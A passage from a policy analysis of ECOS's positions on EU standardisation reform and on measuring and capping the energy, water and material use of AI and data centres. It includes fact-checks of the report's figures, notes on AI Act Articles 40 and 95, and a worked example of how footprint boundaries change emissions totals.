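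Other parts of the proposal match what ECOS asked for in December 2025, including clearer deadlines and a defined role for common specifications as a fallback. ECOS will probably worry more about two time-saving measures. The Commission wants to make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, and to let other standards organisations contribute to urgent or highly specialised work. Aissani and Ruiz had warned that this could bring in more standards from industry forums that follow private rules and give civil society no meaningful role. They wanted any body writing a harmonised standard to guarantee Annex III organisations free and effective access. The Commission promises conditions and safeguards for outside specifications, and the strength of these may matter more to ECOS than whether it gets a vote at CEN.

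Parliament and the member states in the Council must now examine the proposal, so supporters of a veto can still seek an amendment. They may find it easier to win support for practical help with participation. The EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society, calls for funding, training and simpler access to strengthen participation by small firms, trade unions and civil society in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*.

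SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published with two other business associations on 3 December, welcomes the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation of small firms. One of those associations, SMEunited, had already warned in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the plan could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. ECOS, by contrast, wants extra powers mainly where standards support EU legislation, so the Annex III organisations may not campaign for the same amendments.

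## What ECOS wants measured and limited in AI's use of energy, water and materials

ECOS makes its most detailed demands on AI in a report on data centres, which house the servers that run AI. Tsougka (2024), in *ECOS to expand its work on the environmental impacts of data centres*, announced the project with Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, and named the Green Screen Catalyst Fund as its funder. The report, *From innovation to overshoot*, came out in September 2025. In it, Tsougka and Warso (2025) argue that the EU relies too much on making data centres efficient and should also limit what they consume. They treat AI as a major cause of the growth in data centres, alongside video streaming, cloud gaming and social media.

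### Why efficiency is not enough for ECOS

Better chips and cooling have cut the energy each digital task needs. Tsougka and Warso accept this but argue that cheaper computing encourages more use, which cancels the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when total consumption ends up higher than before. For example, if the energy per AI task falls by 90%, total consumption still rises once people run more than ten times as many tasks.

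Data from 2026 fit this pattern. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, a summary of new analysis by the International Energy Agency. The agency expects data centres' electricity use to double by 2030, and AI-focused centres' use to triple, even though energy use per AI task is falling faster than for any earlier technology. Enlit, an energy trade publication, puts that fall at tenfold or more a year.

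These figures do not prove a rebound in the strict sense, because AI use might have grown quickly even without efficiency gains. Models improved, and five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025. But ECOS's conclusion depends only on the weaker claim that efficiency has not reduced total consumption, and there is good evidence for that.

Tsougka and Warso argue for sufficiency, which means cutting total resource use by questioning demand. They want operators to use existing data centres fully before building new ones, justify any expansion and store less duplicate data. They also want society to prioritise essential uses of AI, such as health care, education and science. Their examples of non-essential uses include targeted advertising, social media recommendations, high-frequency trading and chatbots for trivial queries.

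Such a ranking is hard to apply because the value of AI depends on the particular use, while a regulator can usually see only the type of application. The same chatbot on the same servers can answer a trivial question and then help a patient understand a diagnosis. Even advertising is hard to classify. The European Environment Agency's *Artificial intelligence and sustainable consumption in Europe* notes that AI increasingly influences online purchases and could support sustainable practices or reinforce resource-intensive ones. To sort individual requests, someone would have to inspect what people ask and decide whose purposes count.

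A binding cap on total energy use would avoid this problem, because companies and users would decide what to give up. ECOS could reply that the highest bidder would then get the capacity, and an advertiser can usually outbid a school. That is a fair point, but it is a better argument for reserving capacity for a few public services than for ranking every use of AI. The proposal ECOS cites from The Shift Project, a French think tank, is narrower and easier to defend. It would sort IT services into four classes in advance, so that operators could reduce the least important ones when electricity is short.

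### Common methods and binding caps

Tsougka and Warso divide their recommendations into four groups. The last column of the table is an inference about the tools each group would need.

| Group | Main demands | Likely tools |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on more than efficiency | Binding targets for cutting energy use and emissions, newly built renewable supply, targets for reusing equipment | Law |
| Prioritise transparency | Common reporting methods, public funding only for operators that show environmental and social progress | Standards for the methods, law to make them compulsory |
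| Adopt sufficiency principles | Full use of existing centres, justified expansion, less unnecessary computing and storage | Planning rules and company decisions |
| Give society a choice | Early consultation of local communities, awareness campaigns, labels for AI services | Law, with standards behind the labels |

Standards matter most to the transparency group. ECOS wants them to contain common methods for calculating emissions and for life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's impacts from mining and manufacture to disposal. The methods should cover energy, water, emissions and materials. Results from existing tools are often not comparable because some tools count only the electricity a data centre uses in operation, while others include the manufacture of its equipment.

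ECOS also wants to keep renewable energy certificates, called guarantees of origin in the EU, out of the accounts. A company can buy them separately from its electricity, so it can claim to run on 100% renewable power while drawing from a grid that uses coal and gas. The report's summary would exclude certificates only if companies use them to offset emissions instead of avoiding them, but the main text rejects them outright, together with carbon credits. An outright ban is simpler to enforce, but it could treat a company that helped to finance a new wind farm like one that bought cheap certificates from an old dam.

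Tsougka and Warso do not expect better data to solve the problem. They argue that operators already know enough to act and that waiting for perfect data delays "binding limits and meaningful structural changes". This agrees with ECOS's general view that legislators should make the political choices and leave technical detail to standards committees. They are partly right about the data. A data centre's electricity meter is enough to enforce a cap on the whole site, but a cap on one AI service would need an agreed way to divide the energy of shared servers. They also give no level or date for their caps beyond alignment with EU climate goals, so readers cannot judge what the caps would cost or which projects they would stop.

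### The 500 kW threshold

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive makes data centres report their energy and water use, but only if their installed IT equipment can draw at least 500 kW. ECOS objected that many smaller centres are less efficient, so leaving them out makes the data unrepresentative. It thought even the 100 kW threshold in earlier drafts was too high. It wanted every centre to report its annual energy use and a basic efficiency ratio, and larger ones to report more.

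The Commission's draft of July 2026 keeps the 500 kW threshold. According to *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), by the law firm Linklaters, the draft would give data centres above the threshold an A-to-G label and let smaller ones join voluntarily. The smaller centres that join will probably be those that expect a good grade, so including them would not make the data more representative. The threshold matters less for AI, because the large clusters that train AI models need far more than 500 kW.

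The label's design is a bigger problem for ECOS's argument about total consumption. One grade uses power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its IT equipment uses, and the other uses litres of water per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. A centre that doubles in size can keep the same grades while using twice as much energy and water. The Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) adds that the March version of the scheme ignored the efficiency of the IT equipment.

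The July draft also made the basic indicator for guarantees of origin easier to meet by no longer requiring the certificates to come from the data centre's own electricity market zone. A separate indicator for new capacity, which requires matching in time, is closer to what ECOS wants.

The European Commission's *Minimum performance standards for EU data centres* describes a study meant to prepare possible binding rules. The study began in January 2026 and is due to last about two years. Its stated aim is better performance, with no mention of a cap on total use. The Commission has also proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, and the EESC is drafting an opinion on it. When the Act was still being planned, ECOS criticised the aim of tripling EU data centre capacity within five to seven years without binding environmental safeguards.

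### Checking the figures

Several of the report's most striking numbers are wrong or hard to verify. The clearest mistake is in a comparison about water. Tsougka and Warso say European data centres use 43.2 billion litres of water a year, "enough to fill roughly 173 million Olympic-size swimming pools". At 2.5 million litres per pool, that much water would fill about 17,280 pools, so their comparison is too high by a factor of 10,000.

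The 43.2 billion litres is itself a rough estimate from Savills' *European Data Centres* (2023), a property company's market report. Savills assumed that a data centre uses 26 million litres a year per megawatt and that 20% of European centres use liquid cooling. The total matches the roughly 8,300 MW of European capacity in Savills' *European Data Centres* (2022):

8,300 MW × 20% × 26 million litres per MW ≈ 43.2 billion litres

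But Savills took the 20% from liquid cooling's share of sales in the cooling market, not its share of data centres. The 26 million litres is also high, at about 3 litres per kilowatt-hour at full power. The Commission's draft label gives its worst grade to anything above 1 litre. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the remaining 80% of centres use no water.

Other evidence does not settle the total. In techUK's industry survey, *Understanding data centre water use in England*, 51% of sites used waterless cooling. The engineering firm Arup cites an IEA estimate that the world's data centres use 560 billion litres a year. Savills's figure would be about 8% of that, which is plausible, although the two estimates may count different things. ECOS's concern about local shortages does not depend on the European total, because a single large centre can strain supplies in a dry region.

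The electricity claims come from the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2025* (2025), which found that buildings, including homes, offices and data centres, accounted for nearly 60% of the growth in all electricity use in 2024. An ECOS graphic instead attributes 60% of the growth in buildings' electricity demand to data centres. Buildings used over 600 TWh more in 2024 than in 2023, so ECOS's version would mean that data centres added more than 360 TWh in a single year, compared with about 70 TWh in 2025.

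Another caption in the ECOS report says that world energy demand grew by 4.3% in 2024 and attributes the growth "largely to AI". The 4.3% figure is for electricity demand; total energy demand grew by 2.2%. The IEA's *Growth in global energy demand surged in 2024* (2025) attributes the rise in electricity use to record temperatures, industry, electric transport, data centres and AI. ECOS is more careful in its main text, where it calls AI-driven data centres "a major structural factor" in electricity growth.

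The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* puts the total increase in electricity demand in 2025 at around 800 TWh, so data centres contributed about 9% of it. In the United States they contributed around half. ECOS would have had a stronger case with regional figures such as this one or its own report's figure for Ireland, where data centres use about 18% of the electricity.

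ECOS cites a 2024 *Guardian* article for the claim that data centre emissions are 662% higher than companies disclose, or 7.6 times the disclosed amount. ECOS does not say which companies, years or accounting method the figure covers, so the figure should not be applied to the whole sector. It could depend heavily on whether companies subtract renewable energy certificates from the emissions they disclose.

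The claim that AI models such as ChatGPT use two litres of water for every 10 to 50 queries, or 40 to 200 millilitres per query, comes from *The Times*. ECOS doesn't say which model or data centre the figure describes, or whether it includes water used to generate electricity. ECOS's *From innovation to overshoot*, an infographic that accompanies the report, applies the range to "AI models" in general, without mentioning ChatGPT. Any fixed figure per query soon goes out of date because energy per task is falling so quickly, and a simple question can use far less than a long task for an AI agent.

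Correcting the errors undermines the impression that AI causes most of the world's growth in electricity demand, but not the case for measuring and limiting resource use, which rests on the growth in total consumption. The three clear mistakes all exaggerate the problem, which is awkward for ECOS because it asks companies for accurate environmental data.

### What the AI Act asks for

During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed stronger rules that would have made companies measure the energy and resource consumption of high-risk systems and foundation models, the large models on which others build their products (AlgorithmWatch, 2023). The final Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document known or estimated energy consumption but does not limit it.

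Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standards for reporting and recording an AI system's use of resources. These standards should aim to improve that use, for example by cutting the energy that a high-risk system needs over its life cycle. The request must also cover the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the standards bodies have not yet delivered these standards.

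Even a finished standard might have little legal force. Under Article 40, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the presumption of conformity covers only the Act's own requirements, and those for high-risk systems do not limit energy or water use. A cited standard could be more useful for general-purpose models, because their providers must document energy consumption.

Article 95 relies on voluntary codes of conduct, which should have clear objectives and indicators. The Commission's AI Office and the member states must encourage companies to assess and minimise their systems' environmental impact, for example through energy-efficient programming. Companies or their associations can write the codes themselves.

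JTC 21's contribution is the technical report CEN/CLC/TR 18145, published in February 2025 and described in iTeh Standards' *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence*. It covers AI's use of energy, water, land and hardware, ways of estimating a carbon footprint, and the environmental benefits of AI. It offers information and good practice to support voluntary corporate responsibility and the writing of later standards. As a technical report, it sets no requirements for companies, and the Commission cannot cite it as a harmonised standard, so it gives no presumption of conformity.

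ISO/IEC's *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025), known as TR 20226, is a similar international report but closer to ECOS's concerns. It leaves out the benefits of AI and has a section on consumption patterns and rebound effects, which has no equivalent in the European report's table of contents. It also covers the supply chain from mines and smelters to abandoned devices. JTC 21's newer project on evaluating environmental impact could turn some of this material into requirements.

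Outside the standards committees, the Commission is also developing a method for measuring the energy consumption and emissions of AI. It opened a consultation on this in April 2026, which ran until 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The answers will feed into a measurement framework and possibly an energy label for AI. *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Jones, 2026) lists the data under consideration, including computing resources, electricity, hardware details and data centre overheads, for both training and inference (running a finished model).

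The consultation is narrower than ECOS's list because it covers energy and emissions but not water or materials. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission aimed it at model developers, companies that deploy AI and their suppliers. It makes sense to ask these companies because they have the data. But the resulting label will also affect them, and environmental groups are not among the intended respondents.

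### How a boundary changes the result

Calculating a footprint requires first deciding which activities to count. Suppose an AI model answers 10 billion requests in its lifetime. Its servers use 20 GWh for inference and 12 GWh for training, on a grid that emits 250 tonnes of CO₂ per GWh. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to both, and the model's share of the emissions from manufacturing the hardware is 2,400 tonnes.

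| What the method counts | Total emissions | Per request |
|---|---|---|
| Inference servers only | 5,000 tonnes | 0.50 g |
| Inference with overheads | 6,000 tonnes | 0.60 g |
| Inference and training with overheads | 9,600 tonnes | 0.96 g |
| All of this plus hardware | 12,000 tonnes | 1.20 g |

The widest boundary gives the same model a footprint 2.4 times as large as the narrowest does. The choice of boundary can also change which of two models looks better. A rival model might answer as many requests and emit 7,000 tonnes from inference with overheads, but only 2,500 tonnes from training and hardware. It would look worse than the first model if the method counted only inference with overheads (7,000 tonnes against 6,000) and better if it counted everything (9,500 against 12,000).

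Renewable certificates make the difference larger. If the first company buys certificates for all its electricity and the method treats that electricity as emission-free, its inference footprint falls to zero, but the widest boundary still includes the 2,400 tonnes from hardware. ECOS's demands for a full life-cycle method and for excluding certificates therefore depend on each other.

A wider boundary does not necessarily make a measurement more accurate. Companies share servers between many models, which makes it hard to measure the impact of any one system, according to *AI's environmental footprint*, a research article by the telecoms company Orange. Dividing a model's training emissions among its requests also requires an estimate of how many requests it will answer. A reasonable method could report inference, training and hardware separately, so that readers can see which figures are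 measured and which are estimated.

Kenny's *Water use in AI and Data Centres* counts both the water that cools the servers and the water that power stations need. A method that covered only the data centre would favour cooling systems that save water on site but use more electricity.

Companies have an interest in these choices. A developer that uses a lot of resources for training would prefer to count only inference, and a chip maker may want to leave out manufacturing. Arcep (2025), the French telecoms regulator, has called for a common method based on life-cycle assessment, so ECOS would not be alone in arguing for a wide boundary. But someone has to make that argument while the experts are writing the method, and ECOS has been less active in JTC 21 than the other Annex III organisations. The method could also become binding. According to Euronews (2024), Kilian Gross, a head of unit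 at the AI Office, told an event in 2024 that once the Commission had a method, it could put it into a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.
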